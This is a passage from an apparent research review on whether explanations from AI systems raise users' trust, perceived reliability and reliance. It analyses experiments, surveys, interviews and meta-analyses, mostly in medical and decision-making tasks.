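Trust also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. They put more trust in the explanations that showed similar meals, the reverse of what people making their own decisions preferred. A researcher who used the prediction task to choose an explanation for real users would therefore have picked the one those users trusted less, though it also happened to be the one that helped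 them catch errors.

The following year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance in their experiment on cognitive forcing. In *Exploring the Effects of Human-Centered AI Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues had 380 people make pricing decisions with an AI's help. Explanations increased reliance, but whether people were raising or lowering a price mattered more, even though that has nothing to do with how trustworthy the AI is.

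Doctors can also trust one format of explanation more than another without making better diagnoses. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI, choosing from three possible diagnoses each time. Every doctor used four formats.

| Format | Trust, out of 5 | Correct diagnoses | Seconds per case |
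|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 96.4% | 92 |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 97.3% | 93 |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 95.5% | 106 |
| Table | 3.02 | 96.8% | 88 |

The doctors' trust differed significantly between formats, but their accuracy did not. They trusted the tables least, although they worked fastest with them. Several who preferred highlighted text said it was familiar or matched how they read clinical notes, which explains why they liked the format but doesn't give them a reason to believe the AI.

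The accuracy result is weak because only about 31 of the doctors' 880 diagnoses were wrong, which left little room for one format to do better than another. Chu and colleagues warn against comparing the two results by their statistical significance. All four versions had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether adding an explanation changes trust.

The doctors did trust the AI less when it was less reliable. The researchers made the AI wrong more often in half of the blocks, and average trust was 2.72 in those blocks compared with 4.66 in the others, a bigger difference than any between formats. The doctors' accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion gets the diagnosis wrong, so even with the less reliable AI, the doctors accepted wrong suggestions in at most 4.5% of cases.

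### What unchanged trust says about over-reliance

In the job-applicant experiment, people moved closer to wrong scores even though their trust in the system did not rise. This is good evidence against inferring that people stay appropriately cautious when explanations make a system seem more reliable but don't make them trust it more.

Asking about trust at a better moment would not have revealed the charts' effect. Hunsicker and colleagues asked after every applicant, including the three whose scores were too low. For those three, the correlation between seeing a chart and trusting the algorithm was −0.01. People who saw charts said they trusted the algorithm about as much as everyone else did, but they gave its wrong scores more weight.

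The evidence is also too weak to assume that explanations cause hidden over-reliance whenever trust stays flat. The effect in the job-applicant experiment was small and came from one type of chart and errors that always went in the same direction. In the car-price experiment, people who saw explanations made slightly more harmful switches, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A rise in trust doesn't prove over-reliance either. The doctors trusted the more reliable AI much more, and they were right to. In the partner-selection experiment, the AI's advice was designed to suit the task, so people who ignored it probably made a mistake. Explanations that persuaded more of them to follow it would have improved their choices.

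To find out whether explanations cause over-reliance, researchers need to show two groups the same wrong AI answers, one with explanations and one without, and count how often each group follows them. They also need to test correct answers, because explanations that made people reject every answer would also reduce reliance on wrong ones. A company that adds explanations to its meal planner and only checks that trust is unchanged still doesn't know whether its users will notice when the planner recommends the wrong meal.

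## What surveys, interviews and reviews add

Most of the experiments so far gave people a single session with a system they had never used. Surveys can cover AI that people already use, and they show which opinions go together, such as whether people who find a system accurate also tend to trust it. Interviews give people's own reasons for trusting a system or holding back. Reviews show how consistent results are across studies, as long as the studies measured the same thing.

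### A survey of AI users in South Korea

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, mainly students and people early in their careers. Each chose an AI system they had used, such as a chatbot, and rated how well it explained itself, how accurate it was and how much they trusted it, among other things. Rehman then linked the ratings in a statistical model. Each link has a path coefficient, which is how many standard deviations higher people tended to score on the second rating if they scored one standard deviation higher on the first. When two ratings both lead to a third, the coefficient for each compares people who scored the same on the other.

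| First rating | Second rating | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Understanding | 0.349 |
| Transparency | Understanding | 0.297 |
| Understanding | Trust | 0.388 |
| Perceived accuracy | Trust | 0.492 |
| Trust | Belief that this trust is well judged | 0.631 |
| Belief that this trust is well judged | Reliance | 0.600 |

Perceived accuracy was more strongly linked to trust than understanding was. This fits the egg and loan experiments, where trust rose when people did much better at the task but not when they only understood the system better. The order is uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.42 to 0.56 for accuracy and 0.31 to 0.47 for understanding).

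In this model, explainability affects trust only through understanding, so its effect is 0.349 × 0.388, or about 0.135. The figure is small partly because the model leaves out other routes. It has no link between explainability and perceived accuracy, although people who thought their system explained itself well also tended to think it was accurate (a correlation of 0.545). It also has no direct link from explainability to trust. Judging by the correlations Rehman reported, that link would have been about 0.10.

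The survey can't show whether perceived reliability and trust diverge, because it doesn't score reliability separately. Its accuracy rating combines perceived accuracy with perceived reliability, covering whether a system consistently gives correct and dependable outputs. Its trust rating is meant to capture "cognitive trust", which rests on judgements of competence, reliability and dependability. The accuracy and trust ratings may therefore be linked partly because they cover similar things.

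### Why the survey can't show what explanations cause

Rehman collected all the ratings at one time and did not give or withhold any explanations, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who has used a translation app for years without trouble may trust it, and so feel that she understands it, even if she has never seen an explanation.

The participants also rated different systems, and the survey didn't record which ones. Companies with large budgets may tend to build products that are accurate and also come with good explanations. Ratings of explainability, accuracy and trust would then rise together across products, even if removing the explanations wouldn't change anyone's trust.

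Another problem is that the data are self-reported, and nobody tested whether participants understood their systems or watched how they used them. Participants who trusted their system more were more likely to believe their trust was well judged, but people who trust a bad system too much would probably say the same.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined a questionnaire of this kind with a randomized experiment in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, so their results show how far correlations can mislead. They asked 270 Reddit users in the United States to read a post about Covid vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant only summarized the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts.

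People who saw three functions rated the assistant more versatile, with a standardized effect of 0.392. People who rated it more versatile also rated it more intelligent, with a coefficient of 0.595. Multiplying the two suggests that showing three functions raises perceived intelligence by about 0.23. The effect in the randomized comparison was only 0.128 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Some people probably liked the assistant more than others did and rated it higher on everything, which would inflate the 0.595 coefficient. The same tendency could inflate the coefficients in the Korean survey.

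### How far an impression of capability carries over

About half of the Reddit users also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which gave a short reason for the assistant's output. The panel had almost no effect on perceived intelligence (−0.018), a rating that included perceived competence, and no significant effect on trust after correction. One brief reason may have been too little to change anyone's mind, and only three quarters of the people who saw the panel said afterwards that the assistant had given an explanation.

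Mao and colleagues measured trust as beliefs about the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence. People who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three, with coefficients of 0.651 for ability, 0.493 for integrity and 0.364 for benevolence. So if a better explanation made an assistant seem more capable, it would probably improve people's opinion of its ability more than their opinion of whether it had their interests at heart.

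This plausibly explains how perceived competence could rise faster than trust, but not why trust would stay flat, since even the weakest of the three links is well above zero. The questionnaire also didn't measure perceived reliability or willingness to depend on the assistant.

### What people say about explanations and disagreements

An older study gives a clearer idea of what might change in someone's mind. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) built an AI for technicians who identify the sleep stage in each 30 seconds of a brain recording. It marked the wave patterns behind its answer, for example with boxes. Nine technicians tried it and then gave interviews.

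When the AI agreed with users and had marked the patterns they would have picked, they trusted its answer and moved on. When it disagreed, the explanation changed how they interpreted the disagreement. One technician said that without explanations, they might have decided the AI wasn't accurate enough. After seeing the marked patterns, the technician looked at the recording again to check whether there was good enough reason to overrule the AI. Even one user who didn't find the tool helpful came to think its answers were somewhat reasonable.

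An explanation can therefore protect an AI's reputation when the AI disagrees with the user. The technician in this example came to think better of the AI's judgement but still checked it, which is close to seeing the AI as more reliable without being willing to depend on it. But Hwang and colleagues asked about trust only in interviews, so nobody knows how much perceived reliability or willingness to depend on the AI changed.

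The technicians thought better of the AI but were no better at finding its mistakes. They noticed 28.5% of its wrong answers with or without explanations. Some of its explanations may have seemed convincing even when the answer was wrong.

Clinicians in HIV care also judged an AI by comparing it with their own clinical judgement, according to *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*. If people mostly judge an AI this way, an explanation matters most when it changes how they see a disagreement with the AI, and may change little when they would have agreed anyway.

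### Are there people who call an AI reliable but don't trust it?

In recent interviews, many people find AI useful but don't fully rely on it. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), 18 people tried a tool that labels and summarizes social media posts. Seven said they would use its output as a reference but check it before relying on it, which the study classifies as moderate trust.

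The closest match to the meal planner result is a study from Denmark, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists at an online clinic were interviewed while they used a model on made-up patient records. The model predicted which of four treatments a patient needed, such as treatment for depression or panic disorder. It showed how uncertain it was and which of the patient's answers counted for and against each prediction. These explanations helped the psychologists trust the model, but only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk.

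A psychologist could think the model does its job well and still not want it to make a decision that could harm someone. But doubts about how well the model would handle harder cases may also limit trust. The psychologists wanted it to use written notes as well as questionnaire answers before they trusted it with more complex work, and they asked for continuing evidence of its performance.

Other clinicians hold back because they don't yet know whether the AI is reliable. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist said of AI, "It needs to prove that it works safely in our patients". Higher perceived reliability should raise such a clinician's trust. If most users felt the same, the flat trust ratings in the meal experiment would be harder to explain.

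In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. These results don't show a gap between reliability and trust, because the first question was about what would raise trust and the second was about how good AI is now. A clinician can think current AI is unreliable and also think she would trust it more if she understood it.

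Clear statements that a system is reliable but not trusted may also be rare because people often use "trust" to mean reliability. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier study of rare-disease diagnosis in which trust had two meanings: trust between patients, clinicians and developers, and trust in the technology's reliability and accuracy. Someone who uses the word in the second sense can't call an AI reliable and also say she doesn't trust it.

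Interviews separate trust from reliance more easily. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously. Neither reason requires a high opinion of the AI's answers. But interviews can only reveal reasons that people know about. The people judging job applicants stayed closer to wrong scores when they saw charts, but they might not have been able to tell an interviewer why.

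### Reviews that count different things as trust

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers from January 2023 to June 2025, 20 of which examined explainability. Explanations raised trust in several studies, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. In others, they added mental effort or slowed people down, and sometimes trust didn't improve.

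Some of these differences may come from what the researchers measured. Twelve of the 33 papers did not define trust, and the other 21 took their definitions from nine different sources. In 24 papers, researchers measured trust only by asking people about it. In one of the explainability papers, about an autonomous drone, they measured trust in the engineers. Given such different measures, Abramson and colleagues sensibly did not calculate an average effect.

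Reviews of medical AI report more positive results but define trust more loosely. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 57 studies that measured trust. In 28 of them, people reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI. The review covers working with AI in general, so these figures don't show how often explanations raised trust.

The 28 studies also measured different judgements. Strong and colleagues included studies of doctors' confidence in their own decisions, and their category of self-reported trust covers perceived accuracy. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, the AI agrees, and she feels surer of her diagnosis, a study that recorded this could count as finding higher trust even if her opinion of the AI had not changed.

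*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports higher "trust or confidence" with explanations in 24 of 33 assessments. Seven others found mixed effects, one found no significant effect, and one found lower trust. But the assessments used a mix of trust questionnaires, questions about accepting technology, and ratings of how plausible an explanation looked. A radiologist can find a highlighted area plausible and still disagree with the AI's diagnosis.

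Pooling results from different AI systems can also hide effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another scoping review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very effective systems and lowered it in systems that made many errors. The average effect across both kinds of system could be close to zero even if explanations changed trust usefully in each.

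### How pooling can hide a divergence

The largest attempt to measure how explainability relates to trust is a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis (2025), *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, which combined the results of 90 studies. They found an average correlation of 0.196, which they call moderate in the abstract but weak later in the paper. "Weak" fits better, because a correlation of that size means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

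The results also varied a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis attribute 78.3% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. The true correlation in most studies would then lie between 0.01 and 0.38, so explanations could have almost no link with trust in one setting and a substantial link in another.

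Atf and Lewis treat trust as confidence and predictability. Predictability is close to perceived reliability, especially in questionnaires that ask whether a system responds consistently. Their average may therefore include studies in which explanations made a system seem more reliable but didn't make people more willing to depend on it.

Suppose explanations correlate at 0.3 with perceived reliability but only at 0.1 with trust. Half of the studies measure perceived reliability but call it trust, and the other half measure trust. The average correlation would be 0.2, and the variance between studies would be 0.01. Both figures nearly match those in the meta-analysis, but 0.2 would be wrong for both ratings, and readers would not know from it that the ratings differed.

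This match doesn't prove that mixed measures caused the variation, because differences in explanation quality or task stakes could produce the same numbers. But the meta-analysis can't rule out a divergence between perceived reliability and trust, and its positive average is not evidence that explanations make people more willing to depend on AI.

Counting studies as positive or negative causes a similar problem. A reviewer could record the meal experiment as showing higher trust or no change, depending on whether they relied on its abstract or its detailed results. If the category were "trust or confidence", the rise in perceived reliability might also count as a positive result.

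To find a divergence, a reviewer would have to record perceived reliability and trust separately and compare them within the same study.

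## Which explanations of the divergence fit the evidence

Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations might raise perceived reliability without raising trust, and most are plausible. Many things can lower trust in an AI system, but a cause fits this pattern only if it keeps trust from rising while perceived reliability rises. It must also come from the explanations themselves, because part of the gap in the meal experiment appeared in groups that saw no explanations.

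### Reliability is only one input to trust

Perceived reliability is one of several influences on trust, so a new doubt about something else, such as whose interests the AI serves, can cancel out any trust gained when the AI seems more reliable.

A weighted sum shows how much cancelling this requires:

change in trust = weight × change in perceived reliability + everything else

The weight is the number of points trust rises for each one-point rise in perceived reliability. Nobody has measured it for the meal planner, so 0.5 is only an illustration. In the visual-explanation group of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, perceived reliability rose by 0.72 points, which at a weight of 0.5 should have added 0.36 to trust. Trust fell by 0.28, so other factors must have lowered it by 0.64 in total. With a smaller weight, that total would be smaller, but even with a weight of zero, other factors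 would have to explain the fall of 0.28.

The same calculation works for the groups that saw no explanations.

| Aid | Change in trust expected from reliability | Actual change in trust | Pull from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text explanations | +0.42 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Visual explanations | +0.36 | −0.28 | −0.64 |
| AI confidence levels | +0.36 | −0.22 | −0.58 |
| Human feedback | +0.14 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
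| AI-driven questions | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Performance visualization | −0.22 | −0.78 | −0.56 |

The pull averaged 0.67 points with explanations and 0.50 without them. Explanations could therefore account for only about 0.17 points, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 18. If the weight were about 0.24 instead of 0.5, the difference would disappear.

Trust also fell least in the groups where perceived reliability rose most. A straight line fitted to the six pairs of group averages has a slope of 0.36 points of trust per point of reliability, or 0.16 without the performance-chart group. Some people may simply have liked their aid and rated everything higher, but the pattern is what one would expect if perceived reliability contributes to trust.

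If it does, trust should usually rise with reliability, but by less. Ooge, Kato and Verbert found something like this in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, a study of 37 high-school students using a website that recommended maths exercises. Twelve students saw real explanations, which included an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. Thirteen saw no explanation, and twelve saw a placebo, a sentence that gave no real reason.

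Compared with no explanation, real explanations significantly raised students' ratings of the website's competence (p = 0.029) but not their trust in it, which was measured with a single question (p = 0.137). Still, both ratings tended to be higher with real explanations. A randomly chosen student who saw real explanations had a 72% chance of rating competence higher than a randomly chosen student who saw none, and a 63% chance of rating trust higher, where 50% would mean no difference.

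Trust was probably also somewhat higher with real explanations than in the placebo group, although the paper reports a p-value of 0.937, which would suggest that real explanations lowered it. The test was probably run in the wrong direction, because the test statistic for trust is 47.5, almost the same as the 47.0 for benevolence, which has a p-value of 0.074.

Older research also suggests that the weight isn't tiny. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* describes two experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. The participants' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was.

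If trust is a weighted sum of perceived reliability and other factors, there is good reason to expect it to rise less than perceived reliability. But this can't explain why trust stays flat or falls unless a second cause lowers it.

### Explanations make people surer of themselves

Self-confidence is one possible cause of the divergence. Chen and colleagues suggested that people may learn the task from the AI's explanations and feel less need for the AI, even if they consider it perfectly reliable.

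A similar idea appears in research on industrial automation. Lee (1992) and Lee and Moray (1994), in two papers both titled *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated plant that they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray reported that people tended to use the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted their own manual control, and to take over when they didn't. In this theory, trust and self-confidence are separate, and the choice between manual and automatic control depends on the difference between them. An explanation that raised people's self-confidence without changing their trust in the AI should therefore make them use it less.

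*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) found almost exactly that. In the study, 609 people ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing how many they could sell. For 30 rounds, most participants first chose a number, then saw an AI's number and could switch to it. Some also learned why the designers built the AI as they did, saw a step-by-step diagram of how it reached its number, or both. Another group saw a running comparison of the AI's profits with their own.

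| What people saw with the AI's number | Followed the AI | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Reasons for the design | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| Step-by-step workings | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Reasons and workings | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Running profits | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who got both explanations followed the AI significantly less than people who got only general information (p = 0.015), but their trust was, if anything, slightly higher. The drop for people who saw only the workings was of borderline significance (p = 0.074). Ignoring the AI was usually a mistake, because only 52 of the 609 people earned more than it did.

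Altintas and colleagues call the cause "computational overconfidence", meaning that people who could follow the calculation wrongly believed they could do better than it. They inferred this from participants' comments and did not measure confidence. The experiment ended with ten rounds without the AI, which could have shown whether people had learned anything from seeing the calculation, but the researchers don't report the results.

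Experiments that did measure confidence have had mixed results on whether explanations raise it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with the same three steps as the meal task. Average confidence was 3.66 when people answered alone, 3.61 after they saw the AI's answer, and 3.81 after they saw explanations. Their answers did not improve, with 49.8% correct before the explanations and 48.8% after. Each extra point of initial confidence was also associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with the person's own.

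But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at 5.78 out of 7 with one kind of explanation, 5.70 with another, and 5.78 with none. Both experiments asked how sure people were of decisions they had made with the AI's help. Someone who copied the AI's answer and felt sure of it may have been expressing trust in the AI.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) separates people's confidence in themselves from their confidence in the AI, and reports that people who received AI advice gained more of both than people who received none. So one can rise without the other falling.

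Self-confidence is a good candidate for explaining the meal experiment, because the trust question asked people to compare the AI's judgement with their own. Chen and colleagues didn't measure self-confidence, however. It is a poor candidate when researchers simply ask people how much they trust the AI. People in the bread shop study answered that kind of question, and the explanations changed how often they followed the AI but didn't clearly change how much they trusted it.

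### Explanations expose faults

An explanation can also show that an AI made a mistake on the way to a good answer. A user who sees that the AI labeled a plate of salad "pizza" may still agree with its choice of meal and so consider it reliable so far, but she now has a reason to doubt its next choice. On this account, trust should fall among people who noticed such a mistake, but perceived reliability should not fall as long as the final answers still look right.

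Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the whole system's performance. People also look for such signs in explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, some participants said they treated logical fallacies in the explanations as clues to whether they could trust the decision.

The meal experiment offers less support than the pizza story suggests. Two participants mentioned the imaginary pizza, and one wrote that the mistake "made me want to pick the other one instead". But Chen and colleagues quote both participants from the group that answered the AI's questions and saw no explanations. Perceived reliability didn't rise in that group either, whichever version of the swapped results is correct. It rose most clearly among people who saw the labelled photos, where misread food should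 have been most obvious.

Faults often lower people's opinion of an AI's performance as well as their trust in it. When Nourani and colleagues drew boxes around irrelevant parts of photos, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy. If an explanation makes the AI look both less accurate and less trustworthy, both ratings fall instead of diverging.

Telling people about an AI's fault in advance may not reduce their trust in it. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues gave five groups different introductions to the same AI. One group saw no example predictions. Another, the full-disclosure group, saw one confident and one unconfident example. The limitation group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

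When they later judged individual predictions, people in the limitation group rated their trust about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than the group that saw no examples, and their estimates of the AI's accuracy were also about 6 points higher. Neither rating differed significantly from the full-disclosure group's, so the examples may have had more effect than the warning. Perhaps people also give some credit to a company that admits its product's weaknesses.

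Reading a warning is different from catching an AI in a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that visible errors are harmless. But trust and perceived accuracy both rose. Exposed faults could separate the two ratings only when the outputs still look good, and no experiment here has measured both ratings while comparing harmless faults with harmful ones.

### High expectations are disappointed

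Chen and colleagues suggest that some participants expected more from the AI than it delivered. A well-written explanation could make this worse by raising expectations that later answers don't meet. If so, trust should fall most among people who expected the most, and it should fall further among them than in a similar group that saw no explanations.

There is good evidence that disappointment lowers trust. In the job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, surprise at a score accounted for the whole effect of inaccurate scores on trust. Surprise was also linked to a larger drop in trust than in perceived competence, so disappointment could in principle cancel a gain in trust while leaving some of the gain in perceived competence.

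In the bread shops, half of the participants faced steady demand of 450 to 550 loaves a day, and the other half faced erratic demand of 50 to 950. Trust started at about 4.4 in both groups, then rose to 4.82 with steady demand and fell to 3.82 with erratic demand. Yet following the AI would have raised profits by 27% with erratic demand and by only 3% with steady demand. Altintas and colleagues think people judged each order by whether it matched that day's sales. If so, people lost trust because they expected the AI to predict sales that no AI could have predicted.

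Neither result shows that explanations disappoint people. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts did not make wrong scores more surprising, and people trusted the AI less when demand was erratic, whether or not they saw its workings.

There is little sign that disappointment caused the low trust here, although it can do so in other cases. Most participants never learned which of the meal planner's answers were right, so they could tell when they disagreed with the AI but not when it was wrong. Trust did fall among the users who had trusted it most, but that could also be regression to the mean.

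### Explanations take effort

Reading an explanation takes effort, and too much effort may make a user resent the system or feel less sure of its output. If so, more demanding explanations should lower trust more, while perceived reliability depends on their content.

Chen and colleagues scored each aid for how much information people had to process, so this can be checked. The scores are logarithms of quantities such as the length of a text or the number of percentages on the screen. Judging by the scores, the logarithms seem to be in base 10, although the printed formulas use base 2. In base 10, the text explanations' score of 1.52 would correspond to about 33 words.

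The AI-driven questions scored as the most demanding aid (1.97), and the confidence levels and performance chart as the least demanding (0.60 each). The text and the table differ on whether trust fell furthest in the question group or the chart group. In the other four groups, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 1.75, but the falls in trust were all between 0.22 and 0.33.

The researchers also asked how mentally demanding the task was, but they combined the answers with a rating of the AI's consistency, so the published score doesn't measure effort alone. That score did not differ significantly between the groups. The complexity ratings don't support the effort account either, because people rated the planner as simpler with explanations, if the scale is read as printed.

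Effort does affect whether people use explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the work of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. In their experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce how often people followed wrong advice on easy mazes, but they did on harder mazes, where reading the explanation was much less work than solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

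Those experiments measured over-reliance, not trust, so they can't show that effort lowers trust. Low trust may instead lead people to put in more effort. In the fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One such participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

The best evidence for the effort account remains the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people trusted designs less when they had to wait or answer first. But those designs forced people to make an effort, whereas someone who finds a 33-word explanation tedious can skip it.

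### Users lack control or bear the responsibility

A person can think an AI is reliable and still want to make the decision herself, especially if she will have to answer for the outcome. A nurse who follows the software's advice and gives the wrong dose can't excuse the error by saying the software is usually right. If this explains the gap, giving users more control or less responsibility should raise their trust without changing how reliable they think the AI is.

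The Danish psychologists accepted an AI model only for low-risk work and with safeguards, which fits this account. But they also doubted its performance on harder cases, and interviews can't separate the two causes.

Lack of control is an unlikely cause in the meal experiment. In all six groups, participants made every final choice and could always ignore the AI. Chen and colleagues write that they asked participants how much agency they felt, but the printed questionnaire has no such question and they report no answers. Participants also had almost no responsibility, since nobody ate the meals.

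The car-price study by Matschak and colleagues suggests that being able to shift responsibility to the AI could even increase reliance, but it can't show what happens to trust. Control and responsibility are more promising explanations for a gap between perceived reliability and trust in hospitals than in online experiments. Testing them would require varying who makes the final decision, which none of the experiments described so far did.

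### The questions differ

The remaining possibility is that the gap comes from how the questions were asked and not from people's attitudes. The reliability and trust questions may differ in wording, in what people are asked to compare, or in how many statements are averaged into a score. If these differences cause the gap, it should shrink when researchers ask about both concepts in matching ways and repeat the same questions.

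The results roughly match that prediction. The gap between reliability and trust was clearest in the meal experiment, where the wording of the questions changed between the two ratings, most of all for trust. In the egg experiment, where the wording stayed the same, reliability and trust rose by similar amounts relative to the spread of people's answers. Ventura and colleagues used three similar sliders for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, and the answers were nearly interchangeable.

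In the study by Ooge and colleagues, whether explanations raised students' trust depended on how trust was measured. Besides the single trust question, the researchers calculated a broader trust score from the same students' ratings of competence, benevolence, integrity, transparency and intention to use the website again. Real explanations raised the broader score significantly (p = 0.014), but not the answers to the single question.

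The broad score included transparency, the rating that rose most clearly. Transparency ratings correlated only weakly with whether students said they trusted the website (0.16, compared with 0.68 for competence). An average of many answers is also less noisy than one answer, so it can reach significance when a single question with the same underlying rise does not.

Differences between questions explain the meal result better than any other cause. They apply to all six groups, and most of the effect on trust was also common to all six. They also don't require anyone's attitude to the AI to have changed. But they can't explain a difference between groups that answered the same questions, such as the 0.17 points left over in the weighted sum, if that difference is real. They also don't explain why some clinicians tell an interviewer that an AI is useful and that they would still check its work.

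### Causes that can act together

Most of these causes can operate at once, because they fit into the "everything else" part of the weighted sum. A nurse might think an AI is reliable but resent the time it takes to read its reasons and worry about being blamed for its mistakes. Her trust might not change, even if neither the resentment nor the worry was strong enough on its own to cancel the gain from perceived reliability.

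Self-confidence and question wording explain the divergence better together than separately. Growing self-confidence lowers a trust score mainly when people are asked to compare the AI's judgement with their own, as they were in the meal experiment.

Exposed faults and disappointed expectations overlap so much that researchers could count one effect twice. Someone who sees a plate of salad labeled "pizza" both notices a fault and has an expectation disappointed. But a user who has already read about the AI's limitations might notice a fault without being surprised by it.

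Effort and self-confidence are harder to combine as causes, because a user won't learn much from an explanation so tiring that she stops reading it. A researcher could help separate the two by checking whether people who read the explanations carefully trusted the AI less than people who skipped them. If the careful readers lost trust and also got better at the task on their own, self-confidence would be the more likely cause.

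### Does trust ever rise while reliability stays flat?

Some of these causes could also work in reverse, so that an explanation raises trust without making the AI seem more reliable. The best place to look for this effect is research on explanations with no content, because they tell people nothing about performance and so give them no reason to change their view of reliability.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) took the idea for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* from a well-known psychology experiment, in which a researcher asked people queuing at a library photocopier to let them go first to make a few copies. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

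Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother with a mock nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The table shows how many people in each group agreed with each statement.

| Statement, in short | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
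|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| I understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The placebo seems to have raised trust a lot. The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, but a difference between two people and nine is unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement rose much less for the statement closest to performance, that the algorithm helps achieve goals.

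Participants were not asked about reliability, so this result does not show that trust rose without perceived reliability rising. They also thought the algorithm was more truthful, which is close to thinking it was accurate. Perhaps they took the presence of a reason, even an empty one, as a sign of a competent company. If so, the placebo would have raised perceived reliability too.

The effect may not be dependable either. On the maths website, Ooge and colleagues found no significant difference in any rating between students who saw a placebo explanation and students who saw none. The placebo group had the lowest median scores for competence and integrity, and some students complained that the placebo explained nothing. The placebo group still accepted more recommendations than the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.039).

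*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compares participants' engagement with explanations to the placebo effect. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, and four connected them with greater trust or willingness to act on the AI's advice. But the explanations did not significantly raise scores on a trust questionnaire, so the study does not show a placebo effect on trust. They also did not significantly raise the number of suggestions participants accepted or their confidence in their decisions.

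The running profits in the bread shop raised trust significantly. Altintas and colleagues didn't measure perceived reliability, but it probably rose too, because the profits showed people how well the AI performed. So none of these studies contains a clear case in which trust rose and perceived reliability stayed the same.

Several of the proposed causes would also allow trust to rise without perceived reliability. If trust is a weighted sum of reliability and other factors, it can rise alone when an explanation convinces people that the AI serves their interests. It could also do so if users gained control, if an explanation saved them effort, or if it showed them that a task was harder than they thought and made them less sure of themselves. Differences between the questions used to measure trust and reliability can create a gap in either direction. Exposed faults and disappointed expectations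 can't explain a rise in trust because they can only lower it, although an AI that did better than expected would presumably raise both ratings.
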